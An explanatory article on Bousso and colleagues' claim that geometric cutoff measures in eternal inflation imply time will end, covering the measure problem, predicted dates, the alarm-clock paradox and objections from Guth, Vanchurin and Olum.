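# Bousso and colleagues' argument that eternal inflation predicts time will end

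## Why probabilities in an eternally inflating universe need a cutoff

Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) argued in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* that the usual way of defining probabilities in an eternally inflating universe implies that an observer can run into an end of time, with even odds that ours comes within about four billion years. They claimed only that this conclusion follows from three assumptions, and that anyone who rejects it has to give up at least one of them.

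The argument starts from inflation, the hypothesis that the early universe went through a burst of accelerating expansion. Inflation is eternal if it stops in some places but never everywhere, so the total volume grows without limit.

### How inflation becomes eternal

In cosmology, a vacuum is a stable or long-lived lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. Each vacuum has its own energy density and apparent constants of nature, such as the masses of particles. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, explains that when a box of particles doubles in volume as space expands, its density halves, but the density of a box of vacuum energy stays the same. In general relativity the density sets the expansion rate, H, so a constant positive density gives a constant rate, and distances grow as e^(Ht). In one Hubble time, 1/H, every distance grows by a factor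 of e (about 2.7) and every volume by e³ (about 20).

A long-lived but unstable vacuum can decay into one of lower energy by quantum tunnelling, in which a system crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The new vacuum appears in bubbles, as steam does in boiling water. A bubble's wall requires energy in proportion to its area, while its interior releases energy in proportion to its volume, so small bubbles collapse and only those larger than a critical radius grow. Fluctuations that large are rare. Hebecker (2020), in *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse*, derives a decay rate of the form e^(−S). If one ignores gravity, S = 27π²T⁴ / 2(ΔV)³, where T is the tension of the wall and ΔV is the energy gap between the two vacua, so decay is extremely slow when the tension is high or the gap is small.

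Inflation goes on for ever if bubbles form slowly enough compared with the expansion. Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, gives the condition as Γ ≲ H⁴, where Γ is the number of bubbles that form per unit of four-volume (volume multiplied by time, with the speed of light set to one). A region of width 1/H, over a time 1/H, has a four-volume of about 1/H⁴, so Γ/H⁴ is roughly the number of bubbles expected in it. If that number is well below one, most such regions go a Hubble time (1/H) without forming a bubble, and in that time each grows into about twenty regions of the original size.

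Guth gives a simpler picture in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. In it, a stretch of inflating vacuum is represented by a line. By the time the line has tripled in length, one third of it has decayed into a pocket universe, a region like ours where the original inflation has ended. Each of the two remaining thirds is as long as the original line, and the process repeats in both. After ten rounds there are 1,024 inflating stretches and 1,023 pocket universes. Although less than 2 per cent of the original territory is still inflating, the total inflating length has grown about a thousandfold.

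Eternal inflation can also occur without tunnelling. In other models, the field that drives inflation rolls slowly down an energy slope while undergoing random quantum fluctuations. Guth notes that one Hubble-sized region becomes about twenty in a Hubble time, so the inflating volume grows as long as the field has more than a one-in-twenty chance of jumping up the slope instead of down.

### Infinity divided by infinity

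Eternal inflation produces infinitely many pocket universes, and each may itself be infinite inside. Any event with a non-zero probability therefore happens infinitely often. Bousso and colleagues give the example of a lottery: infinitely many observers win and infinitely many lose, so it is unclear in what sense more of them lose. The same problem arises in predicting a particle's mass or the pattern of the microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe. Every possible result occurs infinitely often, so a prediction needs the ratio of one infinite number to another.

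A ratio of two infinite counts has no definite value because it depends on the order of counting. If the whole numbers are listed in the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, the share of even numbers among the first N tends to one half. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, list them instead as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the even share now tends to one third.

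The whole numbers at least have a natural order, but spacetime has nothing comparable. Guth points out that no pocket universe forms inside the future of another, so observers in different states of motion disagree about which of two formed first. An early paper by Vilenkin, *Making Predictions in Eternally Inflating Universe*, found that comparisons of volume at equal times are "extremely sensitive" to the choice of time variable. Finding the right way to assign probabilities in an eternally inflating universe is called the measure problem.

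### The counting rule and typicality

In a large but finite universe the natural procedure is to count. If N₁ and N₂ are the expected numbers of two kinds of observation, then their probabilities stand in the ratio

p₁/p₂ = N₁/N₂.

Bousso and colleagues adopt this counting rule. Part of its appeal is that it agrees with quantum mechanics for laboratory experiments, as any general rule for the probabilities of observations must. Over many copies of the same laboratory, the outcomes occur in the proportions that quantum mechanics predicts.

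The rule assumes typicality, meaning that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all observers in a specified reference class. Freivogel's version is that we are equally likely to be anywhere consistent with our data. Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, connects the idea to two older formulations, the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin's "principle of mediocrity" and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "self-sampling assumption". Under both, we should treat ourselves as randomly chosen members of a finite reference class.

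Applying typicality can be contentious even there. Freivogel imagines that a fair coin decides whether there is one Earth or two, far apart. He counts the expected number of Earths over both outcomes and concludes that an inhabitant should assign probability 2/3 to the existence of a second Earth. He notes that some philosophers disagree.

The procedure fails for an infinite class because no probability distribution gives equal weight to each member of a countably infinite set. The weights must add up to one, but equal weights add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive.

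### Five cutoffs

A measure is a rule that assigns probabilities in a universe where every observation occurs infinitely often. Bousso and colleagues consider geometric cutoffs, which are measures that count only the events inside a finite region of spacetime chosen by geometry alone, and work out results for five of them.

Proper time, scale factor time and light-cone time are global cutoffs. Each assigns a time to every event in the multiverse, counts everything before a chosen time t₀, and then lets t₀ go to infinity. To define these times, one follows a dense bundle of freely falling worldlines (the paths of objects through spacetime) from a finite patch of space.

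Proper time is what a clock carried along each worldline would read. Scale factor time advances by one unit each time the space around the worldline stretches by a factor of e. An event's light-cone time depends on how many worldlines in the bundle its light could ever reach, measured by the share ε of the starting patch's volume that those worldlines occupied. The light-cone time is −(1/3) log ε. Later events can reach fewer worldlines, so ε shrinks and the time rises.

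The last two definitions are both awkward. Scale factor time becomes ambiguous where worldlines cross, as they do around galaxies, and Freivogel thinks it "just seems wrong" for cosmological predictions to depend on such details. In light-cone time, the time of an event depends on what happens after it, an odd property that Vilenkin objects to.

The causal patch and the fat geodesic are local cutoffs, which follow a single worldline. The causal patch is the region that can send signals to that worldline's endpoint. Its motivation comes from black holes. Physicists once concluded that black holes destroy information, based on calculations that spanned regions out of contact with one another. Many now trust such calculations only within one causally connected region. The cruder fat geodesic cutoff keeps whatever lies within a fixed physical volume around a freely falling worldline.

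Two pairs among the five agree, and one of them is the causal patch and light-cone time. For a worldline chosen at random from the starting patch, the chance that a given event falls inside its causal patch is the chance that light from the event can reach it. That chance is ε, which equals e^(−3t) if t is light-cone time. Averaging the causal-patch count over all worldlines therefore counts every event in the multiverse with a weight of e^(−3t). At late times, eternal inflation settles into a steady state in which all types of event multiply at the same exponential rate, in fixed proportions. A weight that depends only on t doesn't change those proportions, so the two methods give the same probabilities. According to Freivogel, they agree only if the worldline begins in the most stable vacuum of positive energy.

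Similar reasoning links the fat geodesic to scale factor time. By scale factor time t, the density of worldlines has fallen by the same factor, e^(3t), everywhere, so the chance that a random worldline passes close to a given event is again proportional to e^(−3t). This holds only while the worldlines keep spreading apart, so it is only approximate in a universe with galaxies.

### How observation can rule out a measure

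Some cutoffs contradict what we see, so the choice between them is not just a matter of taste. The clearest case is a cutoff in proper time, under which the vacuum that inflates fastest dominates the count. Guth takes that vacuum's growth time to be around 10^(−37) seconds, so the number of pocket universes multiplies by e^(10^37) every second. Wherever one places the cutoff, nearly all the pocket universes before it have only just formed, which is known as the youngness problem. Guth points out the absurd implication that we should be almost certain no civilization in the visible universe is even one second more advanced than ours.

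The measured temperature of the microwave background provides a test. The radiation cools as a pocket universe ages, and ours is now at 2.73 degrees above absolute zero (2.73 K). For an observer to see less than 3 K, the pocket universe must have formed billions of years before the cutoff. The share of pocket universes that formed that early is e^(−3HΔt), where H is the inflation rate and Δt is the age required. With H near 10^38 per second and Δt around 4 × 10^17 seconds, the exponent is of order 10^56. Tegmark, in *What does inflation really predict?*, therefore puts the probability of a temperature below 3 K at about 10^(−10^56), a decimal point followed by about 10^56 zeros.

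Life needs time to evolve, so young universes hold few observers, but the bias toward young universes is far too strong for this to offset it. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (2008) considers observers who evolve a billion years faster than we did and measure 2.9 K. They would vastly outnumber us unless such rapid evolution were less likely by a factor of more than e^(10^60). Observers could also form without evolving. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007), which derives the same conflict with the measured temperature, is named after observers that quantum fluctuations assemble in the early universe. Under proper time, these would be the typical observers.

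A cutoff in scale factor time largely avoids the problem, because a billion years of recent expansion adds very little scale factor time. Observers at 2.73 K are less probable than those at 2.9 K by a factor of only about (2.73/2.9)³, or 0.83, which is too small a difference for any measurement to count as evidence against the cutoff.

The proper time cutoff is ruled out in its original form, but whether it can be repaired is disputed. *Inflationary Cosmology after Planck 2013* (2014) maintains that a properly modified version avoids the youngness problem. Freivogel had reviewed these attempts in 2011 and found no simple, well-defined modification among them that agrees with observation.

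### The measure problem in 2025 and 2026

Cosmologists have ruled out some measures but have not agreed on a correct one. In his lectures, Hebecker narrows the main remaining candidates to three: the light-cone pair, the scale factor pair, and a cutoff based on another kind of horizon. He also allows that there may be no unique correct measure. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025), a wide-ranging rather than specialist work, reports no consensus on a natural measure. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists the measure and youngness problems among inflation's open challenges, and Janssen, also in 2026, calls the measure problem "unsolved".

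*Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic, saying that most approaches lead to similar conclusions even though a full solution is missing. But the missing solution still matters for the models it studies, which are designed to produce black holes in the early universe. The paper finds that typical models of this kind inflate eternally. If regions are weighted by their volume, an observer in such a model should expect a universe far lumpier on large scales than ours, which would rule the model out. Without that weighting the model survives, because it does contain regions like ours. However, volume weighting also supports the argument that inflation starts easily from generic conditions, so dropping it would weaken that argument. The paper leaves open whether these models are viable.

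## The argument that observers can run into the end of time

Cosmologists disagree about which cutoff is correct, but in every geometric cutoff that Bousso and colleagues know of, the boundary passes through the middle of some observers' lives, because a purely geometric rule does not depend directly on matter. They base their argument on this shared feature.

### Clocks that show 1 and never 2

Bousso and colleagues imagine a multiverse full of observers with watches. Each observer is born just before their watch shows 1 o'clock and dies just after it shows 2. Nobody dies early and no watch breaks, so without a cutoff, everyone would see both times. With a cutoff, some observers have only their first sighting counted, because the cutoff falls between the two.

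Let N₁ be the number of sightings of 1 o'clock inside the cutoff and N₂ the number of sightings of 2 o'clock. N₂ observers have the history "1 and then 2", and the other N₁ − N₂ have the history "1 and then nothing". By the counting rule, the probability of the second history is

1 − N₂/N₁.

If 100 observers see 1 o'clock before the cutoff and 60 of them also see 2 o'clock, an observer who sees 1 o'clock has a 40 per cent chance of not seeing 2 o'clock. The example rules out every other cause, so the cutoff must have stopped the other 40. Bousso and colleagues conclude that an observer can run into the end of time, meaning that their worldline ends where it meets the cutoff.

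The conclusion is the same whether or not the observers know which sighting comes next. Suppose they fall asleep after seeing 1 o'clock and wake just before 2 with no memory of having looked. Anyone about to look should then think they are more likely to see 1 o'clock than 2 o'clock, because N₁ is larger than N₂. An observer who keeps her memory knows what the watch will show, but she can still ask which of the two histories will be hers, and "1 and then nothing" has a positive probability.

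The argument uses three assumptions:

- The universe is eternally inflating.
- Probabilities come from a geometric cutoff.
- Probabilities are the relative frequencies of outcomes inside the cutoff.

The first makes the number of observers infinite, the second leaves a finite set that includes interrupted lives, and the third turns the share of interrupted lives into a probability. Blurring the boundary doesn't avoid the result, because if the weight of an event fell gradually from one to zero near the cutoff, some sightings of 2 o'clock would still count for less than the sightings of 1 o'clock that came before them.

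### Why a later cutoff does not help

With a global cutoff, exponential growth keeps the interrupted observers from becoming a negligible share of the total as the cutoff time t₀ goes to infinity.

Suppose that the number of births doubles every hour, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8, and that each person sees 1 o'clock at birth and 2 o'clock an hour later. If the cutoff comes just after the fourth round of births, 7 of the 15 people born so far have seen 2 o'clock, and the cutoff stops the other 8, or 53 per cent, from seeing it. If the cutoff comes an hour later, those 8 people see 2 o'clock, but 16 newborns do not, so the share cut off is 16 out of 31. After ten rounds it is 512 out of 1,023, and it approaches one half as the number of rounds grows.

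The general result takes only a few lines. At late times the number of births before time t, N_b(t), grows as e^(γt), where γ is the growth rate. If everyone lives for a time Δt, the people who have died by time t are those born before t − Δt. The number of deaths is therefore

N_d(t) = N_b(t − Δt) = e^(−γΔt) N_b(t),

and the share of lives that the cutoff interrupts is

1 − N_d/N_b = 1 − e^(−γΔt).

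The time t cancels, so a later cutoff interrupts the same share. In the doubling example, e^(γΔt) is 2, so the share is one half. Bousso and colleagues put γ at about 3. Guth and Vanchurin put it slightly below 3 for scale factor time, because some of the inflating volume decays.

Since the formula holds for any Δt, every system, whether a person or a galaxy, faces the same constant risk per unit of global time. Nobody can tell how near the cutoff is, because a multiverse in a steady state looks the same at all late times.

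Freivogel compares the situation to a population that grows exponentially until doomsday. However late doomsday comes, a fixed share of everyone who ever lived is alive when it does. He adds that with slower growth the share would go to zero. If one person were born every hour, doomsday would interrupt one life in four after four hours and one in 100 after 100 hours. Guth and Vanchurin, who reject the end of time, agree that the share stays above zero in eternal inflation but dispute what it means.

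Another objection is that any particular observer's whole life eventually falls before the cutoff as t₀ increases. Bousso and colleagues reply that we don't know which observer we are, and would not need a measure if we did. We can reason only about a class of observers, and the cutoff interrupts the same share of lives in that class at every late t₀.

### Whether the interrupted lives are an artifact

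Guth and Vanchurin regard an observer whose worldline meets the cutoff between her 39th and 40th birthdays as simply a 39-year-old. Similarly, a survey of all the clocks on Earth today would find some new ones that have struck 1 but not yet 2, which would be no reason to think that clocks might vanish on the survey date.

Bousso and colleagues answer this charge with two finite civilisations unrelated to inflation. The numbers from the doubling example fit both. In one, births stop after the fourth round and everyone alive lives out the hour, so the civilisation's full history contains 15 sightings each of 1 o'clock and 2 o'clock. In the other, a comet kills everyone just after the fourth round, so there are 15 sightings of 1 o'clock but only 7 of 2 o'clock.

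A sample of each civilisation taken an hour earlier, just after the third round, contains 7 people, of whom 3 have seen both times and 4 have seen only 1 o'clock. The samples give no way to tell which civilisation will stop having births and which will be hit by the comet. If births stop, the 4 histories are unfinished only because the sample was taken too early, and the true probability of an interrupted life is zero. The comet does interrupt lives, and the sample's share of 4 in 7 is already close to the true share of 8 in 15.

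We need the full ensemble to settle whether interrupted lives are real. People will only ever make a finite number of clocks on Earth, so we can ask what share of all of them strike 2. In eternal inflation the set of observers is infinite, and shares of it are undefined without a cutoff. Bousso and colleagues therefore hold that the cutoff defines the ensemble, rather than sampling from a larger one, and that this ensemble contains interrupted lives. Bousso told Than (2010), in *Time Will End in Five Billion Years, Physicists Predict*, that cutoffs can't serve "as mere mathematical tools that leave no imprint".

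This is the most contestable step, because it goes from a claim about how to define probabilities to a claim about what exists. A critic can accept that shares of an infinite set are undefined and still maintain that every observer in the set sees 2 o'clock, since that claim is about each observer and does not depend on shares. Olum does not regard the end of time as inevitable, but he offered Than a precedent for such a step. Many physicists, he said, once thought of quarks as a useful calculating tool, and everybody now believes they are real. But physicists accepted quarks because they accounted for a large number of particles found in accelerators, and the end of time would need some comparable success.

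Another response is to consider only the cases in which time continues. Bousso and colleagues compare this to asking what tomorrow's weather will be if it doesn't rain. The question is reasonable, and the answer might be sun with probability x and snow with probability 1 − x, but asking it doesn't make rain less likely. In the clock example, assuming that time continues leaves only observers who see both times, so the two sightings are equally likely by construction.

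The supposition is also hard to state for experiments of variable length, such as waiting for a radioactive atom to decay. One could count an outcome only if the longest possible run of the experiment would finish before the cutoff. Bousso and colleagues object that this rule is ill-defined, because any event in an outcome's causal past could be treated as the start of the experiment.

### The predicted dates

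Every geometric cutoff they consider gives time a chance of ending, but how soon depends on the cutoff. Bousso and colleagues calculated the time left for an observer in a universe 13.7 billion years old:

| Cutoff | Mean time left | Even odds that time ends within |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal patch, light-cone time | 5.3 billion years | 3.7 billion years |
| Fat geodesic, scale factor time | about 5 billion years | 3.3 billion years |
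| Proper time | far less than a second | far less than a second |

The prediction is a continuing risk that time will end, though Than's headline presented the mean as a fixed date. Once dark energy, which drives the present acceleration, dominates completely, the expansion rate and the risk per year both become constant. An observer who is still here in four billion years would therefore face much the same odds again.

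The causal-patch figure comes from the cosmic event horizon. Davis and Lineweaver's *Expanding Confusion* defines this as the distance light can travel between a given moment and the infinite future. In the standard model of cosmology, galaxies are crossing our event horizon now. We can still receive the light they emitted before they crossed, but nothing they emit afterwards will reach us.

Bousso and colleagues assume that our vacuum decays slowly enough to ignore, in which case the boundary of a causal patch is the event horizon of the worldline at its centre. On a map that expands with the universe, galaxies stay where they are and the horizon closes in on the centre. Its radius on that map at time τ is

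χ_E(τ) = ∫ dτ′/a(τ′), taken from τ to infinity,

where a is the scale factor, the size of the universe relative to some fixed moment. We can't assume that we sit at the centre, since the patch may follow any worldline, so the calculation treats us as equally likely to be anywhere inside the present horizon. For an observer at distance χ from the centre, time ends when the horizon has shrunk to χ. Half of the observers have met it once the enclosed volume on the map has halved, which happens when the radius has shrunk by about 21 per cent. With the measured expansion history, that takes 3.7 billion years.

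The fat geodesic's figure of 3.3 billion years can be checked by hand. Expansion carries matter out of the fixed volume that this cutoff keeps. As *Geometric origin of coincidences and hierarchies in the landscape* (2010) shows, the mass inside is proportional to the density of matter, which falls as 1/a³. Half of today's observers will therefore have left by the time cosmic volume has doubled.

Bousso and colleagues took their inputs from a satellite that mapped the microwave background. *Five-Year Wilkinson Microwave Anisotropy Probe (WMAP) Observations* (2008) combines the satellite's data with galaxy and supernova measurements and gives an expansion rate of 70.5 kilometres per second per megaparsec. At that rate, distances grow by about 7.2 per cent per billion years. A volume doubles when distances have grown by a factor of 1.26, whose natural logarithm is 0.231, so at a constant rate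 doubling would take 0.231/0.072, or 3.2 billion years.

The expansion rate will fall a little, however, because it is proportional to the square root of the total density. Matter makes up about 27 per cent of that density today, and dark energy makes up the rest. When the volume has doubled, matter will be half as dense, the total density will be 86 per cent of today's, and distances will be growing by 6.7 per cent per billion years. At an average rate of 6.9 per cent, the volume doubles in 3.3 billion years, as in the table. *Planck 2018 results. VI. Cosmological parameters* (2018) gives a slower expansion rate, 67.4 kilometres per second per megaparsec, which raises the doubling time to about 3.5 billion years.

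The same quantities give a chance of about one in five million that time will end in the next thousand years, whichever measure is used. Volume is now growing by about 22 per cent per billion years, so about one observer in 4.6 million leaves the fat geodesic every thousand years. The causal patch's horizon is about 16 billion light-years away and sweeps past the galaxies there at the speed of light. In a thousand years it crosses a shell a thousand light-years thick, which holds about one part in 5 million of the enclosed volume.

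These estimates treat matter as evenly spread and the density of dark energy as constant. The assumption of constant density is less secure than it was in 2010. *ΛCDM* (2025) describes evidence, at three to four standard deviations, that dark energy varies, based on a survey of more than 20 million galaxies combined with other data. If dark energy faded, volume would take longer to double and the fat-geodesic date would be later. If the expansion stopped accelerating for good, there would be no event horizon from which to calculate the causal-patch date.

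### What anyone could observe

Even if time ended for a nearby object, nobody would see it happen under the causal patch or light-cone cutoff. The boundary is spacelike or null, so nothing can travel along it, except light where it is null. Light from the place where a clock meets the boundary can't get back inside, so anyone who could see the clock's end would already have met the cutoff.

The fat geodesic is different because its boundary surrounds a worldline like the wall of a tube, and signals can cross the wall inwards. When a system leaves the tube, time ends for that system, but an observer who stays inside still sees it and can even exchange messages with it. Bousso and colleagues say that data on the boundary encode the system's image and replies, and that in practice one finds those data by first working out the larger spacetime. The fat geodesic is therefore not a self-contained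 description of the world, unlike the causal patch. Bousso and colleagues leave open one way an approaching end might be noticeable, since a cutoff smeared out over billions of years could have observable effects, depending on the details of the smearing.

Nobody can observe the end of time, but everyone can observe that it has not happened yet. Olum gives an example of how survival can be evidence. A patient about to have heart surgery has a 50 per cent chance of a minor problem and a 50 per cent chance of a severe one that few people survive. If she wakes up, she should think it very likely that the problem was minor, even though she could not have observed her own death. If the chance of surviving the severe problem were 5 per cent, for instance, the probability of the minor one would rise to about 95 per cent.

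The same reasoning gives the youngness problem in another form. Under the proper time cutoff, the risk that time ends depends on the shortest Hubble time of any inflating vacuum, which Bousso and colleagues suggest may be close to the Planck time, about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds. The chance of surviving one second would then be roughly e^(−10^43), so surviving even that long would rule out the cutoff. Survival is almost no evidence against the other four cutoffs, since under them the risk over all 5,000 years of recorded history was only about one in a million.

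Bousso and colleagues also find an indirect trace of the end of time in the cosmological constant, the energy density of our vacuum. The constant began to dominate the expansion roughly when observers appeared, and the causal patch accounts for this coincidence. Large values of the constant are more common among vacua. But once the constant dominates, matter leaves the patch exponentially, so a value large enough to dominate long before observers appear leaves few observers in the patch to count. The most likely value is therefore one that begins to dominate at about the time observers live.

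That explanation depends on leaving some observers out of the count. Suppose that one generation of observers lives when the cosmological constant begins to dominate and another lives when the universe is ten times older, with the same number of observers per unit of mass in each. The prediction holds only if the later generation counts for much less, and Bousso and colleagues say that its missing members are those for whom time has ended. But someone who treats the cutoff as a step in computing a limit, as Guth and Vanchurin do, would get the same count from the equivalent light-cone cutoff. The successful prediction is therefore evidence for the cutoff, but not for the claim that time ends there.

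## The alarm-clock paradox and whether the cutoff is real

Bousso and colleagues also argue for the end of time from a puzzle that Guth described to them in conversation, known as the alarm-clock paradox or the Guth-Vanchurin paradox. They argue that the probabilities from a geometric cutoff are inconsistent unless time can end. Guth and Vanchurin accept those probabilities but deny that they are inconsistent.

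### A fair coin that no longer looks fair

An experimenter tosses a fair coin and hides the result from a volunteer, who then goes to sleep. An alarm wakes her after a short time if the coin landed heads and after a long time if it landed tails. She wakes not knowing how long she has slept and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

A global time cutoff gives a different answer from the obvious one half. Suppose that people run this experiment all over the multiverse, which grows fourfold between the short alarm and the long one, and that 800 volunteers fell asleep early enough for a short sleep to end before the cutoff. Half of them got heads, so 400 have woken from short sleeps. Only a quarter as many volunteers, 200, fell asleep early enough for a long sleep to end before the cutoff. Half of those got tails, so 100 have woken from long sleeps. A waking volunteer therefore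 has an 80 per cent probability of having had the short sleep. If the multiverse grows by a factor Z between the alarms, the probability is Z/(Z+1), however late the cutoff comes.

Suppose the volunteer goes back to sleep without learning the result, and the experimenter wakes her just after the long alarm would have rung. This second waking comes equally long after the toss whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the cutoff excludes as many heads as tails and the probability of heads returns to one half.

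Nobody would notice the effect. At the growth rate behind the fat-geodesic date, volume takes nearly seven billion years to grow fourfold, and eight hours of sleep shifts the odds by about two parts in ten trillion. But a rule for probabilities should be coherent even where its effects are tiny, and this one looks incoherent if everyone wakes. The volunteer thought the odds were even when she fell asleep, and she already knew she would wake, so she learns nothing by waking and has no reason to change those odds.

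If time can end, waking is evidence that a volunteer had the short sleep, which follows heads. In the example, all 400 volunteers with short sleeps wake before the cutoff, but only 100 of the 400 with long sleeps do. The chance of waking is therefore 1 after heads and 1/4 after tails. A volunteer who starts with even odds should raise her probability of heads to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80 per cent, when she wakes. By the second waking, she has survived the same length of time whichever way the coin landed, so her survival no longer favours heads.

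Bousso and colleagues also put the argument in terms of reference classes. Half of all people who fall asleep have their alarms set for a short sleep, but four-fifths of all people who wake have had one. If everyone who fell asleep also woke, the two groups would be the same and these shares would be equal. They are not, so some people who fall asleep must never wake.

Local cutoffs lead to the same puzzle. In Hebecker's version, a sleeper wakes and sees mostly short sleepers, because expansion has carried more of the long sleepers beyond the horizon. He presents the paradox as an argument against every geometric cutoff.

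### An infinite universe without a cutoff

Bousso and colleagues hold that only the cutoff defines which events are possible. Guth and Vanchurin reply that one can define an infinite multiverse before choosing any measure. They imagine a simulation on a grid of points, each holding the values of the physical fields there. The simulation starts from a finite initial state. At each step, an update rule representing the laws of physics gives the probabilities of the possible next states, and the grid gains points as space expands.

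The initial state and the update rule define a multiverse with no last moment, just as a starting number and a rule that every number has a successor define the whole numbers. Any real computer would run out of memory simulating the multiverse or listing the whole numbers, but this does not mean that either one ends. On this mathematical-limit reading, the cutoff is only a step in calculating relative frequencies, and it disappears when one takes the limit.

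A cutoff interrupts a fixed share of lives however late it comes, and the example of the whole numbers can also be used to reply to this point. Half of the whole numbers up to N have doubles greater than N. That share stays at one half as N grows, even though every whole number has a double. A property can therefore hold for a fixed share of members at every finite stage and for no member of the infinite set.

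This reply shows that a persistent share of interrupted lives doesn't imply a real end of time. It doesn't show that the actual universe has no last moment, because the model simply assumes there is none. Guth and Vanchurin likewise say that anyone is free to assume that time ends, but that a global time cutoff doesn't require it.

Their answer to the reference-class argument uses a slightly different experiment. Each toss now assigns one volunteer to a short sleep and another to a long one. The experimenters write a report of each volunteer's result, which the volunteer posts on waking. They write short-sleep and long-sleep reports alternately, like odd and even numbers. Short sleepers post theirs sooner, so the order of posting might match the reordered whole numbers, with two odd numbers before each even one. Short-sleep reports then make up half of the total in the order of writing and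 two-thirds in the order of posting.

Guth and Vanchurin agree that the reference-class argument would be compelling for finite classes. In an infinite class, however, the same people can give different frequencies when counted as they fall asleep and when counted as they wake.

### Time-delay bias

Guth and Vanchurin call the general effect time-delay bias. If the delay before a report depends on the result, results with shorter delays are over-represented among the reports that arrive.

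Sleep isn't essential to this. Suppose every experimenter posts one report after a minute and another after an hour, and the number of experiments grows fourfold in the 59 minutes between. At any moment, experimenters across the multiverse are posting four times as many one-minute reports as one-hour reports. An imaginary archivist who received every report as it was posted would rightly give odds of 4 to 1 that a randomly chosen one was a one-minute report.

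A volunteer who adopts the cutoff gives the same odds for the report under her pillow, and she can do so as soon as she hears the plan. The second sleep lasts 59 minutes for someone who had the short sleep and almost no time for someone who had the long one. This reversal favours the long sleep by a factor of four, which cancels the original bias and restores even odds.

The archivist's odds are easier to accept than the volunteer's because he sees a stream of reports in a known order. She has only one report and must decide whether to treat it as a draw from that stream. Guth and Vanchurin claim only that she would be consistent if she did, not that she should, and they test this claim with bets.

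In one thought experiment, a volunteer named Rosencrantz bets the experimenter that he will have the long sleep. When he wakes, he pays her $1 if his sleep was short, and she pays him $4 if it was long. Before any cutoff there are four payments of $1 for each payment of $4, so by that count the bet is fair. But the experimenter stays awake and sees an ordinary fair coin. She has a 50 per cent chance of winning $1 after a minute and a 50 per cent chance of losing $4 after an hour, which looks like a bad bet for her.

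An interest rate reconciles the two views. If money in the bank grows fourfold between the alarms, the $1 she might win early is worth $4 by the time of the later payment, so the bet is fair for her too. Guth and Vanchurin prove more generally that an interest rate equal to the expansion rate of the multiverse gives the break-even odds under a global time cutoff.

The accounts therefore balance, but the result makes the 4 to 1 odds look more like a discount on late payments than a belief about the coin. If the bet is always settled an hour after the toss, the fair odds are even. Guth and Vanchurin say that both answers are right because they answer different questions, one about an experiment that ends when the sleeper wakes and the other about an experiment that ends at a fixed time.

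They use the same distinction to explain why nobody can choose the mass of the Higgs particle by going to sleep. Suppose the universes compatible with our observations come in two equally probable kinds, with different Higgs masses. A physicist who prefers one value could ask a friend to wake her a minute after the measurement if it gives that value, and an hour after it otherwise. Under the cutoff, she should expect on waking to find the mass she wanted. But two hours after the measurement the odds are even, as they would have been if she had stayed awake. Her plan changes only the first hour, when she is awake in one kind of universe and asleep in the other. That hour counts heavily because, in a fast-growing multiverse, most copies of her have only just begun the experiment.

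Guth and Vanchurin add that the bias affects a person directly only if she is unsure of her own age or of how much time has passed. It doesn't change her chance of living to 90.

Guth and Vanchurin concede that some physicists may find time-delay bias "offensively counter-intuitive". They also know of no physical mechanism that would make their rule the right one for predictions. An end of time would justify the rule, because the universe would be finite and probabilities would come from simple counting. But the end of time also lacks a mechanism. Freivogel, one of the four who proposed it, wrote in 2011 that predicting it without any obvious physical cause "seems wrong", although avoiding it seemed to him to require a radical change in thinking about the measure problem.

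### Olum's objection

Olum argues that a measure should also respect ordinary ideas of probability, and he proposes two axioms:

- **No change without news.** A person's probabilities stay the same between two times if she learns nothing new in between and every worldline that includes either time includes both.
- **Agreement.** Indistinguishable observers who meet agree on the chance of any event that they can all observe.

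The condition about worldlines allows for death and duplication. If either is possible, a person can learn something merely from the passage of time.

Olum then describes a machine for which no measure can satisfy both axioms. Every hour, forever, it creates three people who are identical except that one has a blue card in her pocket and the other two have red cards. Nobody looks at the cards. The three meet in a living room, where they know that exactly one of them has the blue card, so each must put her chance of having it at one third.

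They go back to their bedrooms, and the machine silently rearranges the rooms into pairs. It pairs the two people with red cards from the first hour with the people with blue cards from hours one and two. It pairs those with red cards from the second hour with the people with blue cards from hours three and four, and so on. The machine never runs out of partners because it keeps creating people forever. It also slows time in some rooms, so partners created many hours apart meet when both their clocks show 12:30.

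Everyone knew this plan from the start, so nobody learns anything when the doors open. By the no-news axiom, each person's chance of having the blue card is still one third. But every pair contains exactly one blue card, so by the agreement axiom the chance is one half.

A cutoff after ten rounds gives the same shift. By then the machine has created 30 people, 10 with blue cards and 20 with red. It has found partners for everyone with a blue card and for 10 of the people with red cards. The other 10 are waiting for partners who don't yet exist. The blue share is 10 in 30 among everyone created and 10 in 20 among those with partners. If the world ended at that moment, the change would make sense, because a person who met a partner would learn that she wasn't one of the 10 left waiting. If the world goes on, everyone eventually meets a partner and nothing justifies the change.

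The proof doesn't depend on a cutoff, so it covers every possible measure for this toy model. In eternal inflation, however, Olum finds that some measures satisfy both axioms if pocket universes never collide, though he rejects them on other grounds.

He uses another example to show what is wrong with probabilities that change for no reason. At noon a woman is standing outside her house, and she knows that exactly one of its two doors is locked. Her measure gives a 99 per cent chance that the front door is unlocked. She knows that in ten seconds it will give a 99 per cent chance that the back door is unlocked instead, although nobody will touch the locks. One second after noon a tiger appears, and she is a ten-second run from either door.

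If she runs to the front door, she will be nearly sure on arrival that it is locked. If she runs to the back door, as Olum takes Guth and Vanchurin to recommend, she is running for her life towards a door she is nearly sure is locked. He calls both choices "nonsense". An end of time would remove the difficulty, because she would then think that her worldline would probably end within seconds and that the back door was the better choice if it didn't.

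She can use Guth and Vanchurin's treatment of bets to choose a door, because her bet is settled when she reaches it. But she would then have to ignore her present belief about which door is locked, and it is hard to see what use that belief is if it can't guide this choice.

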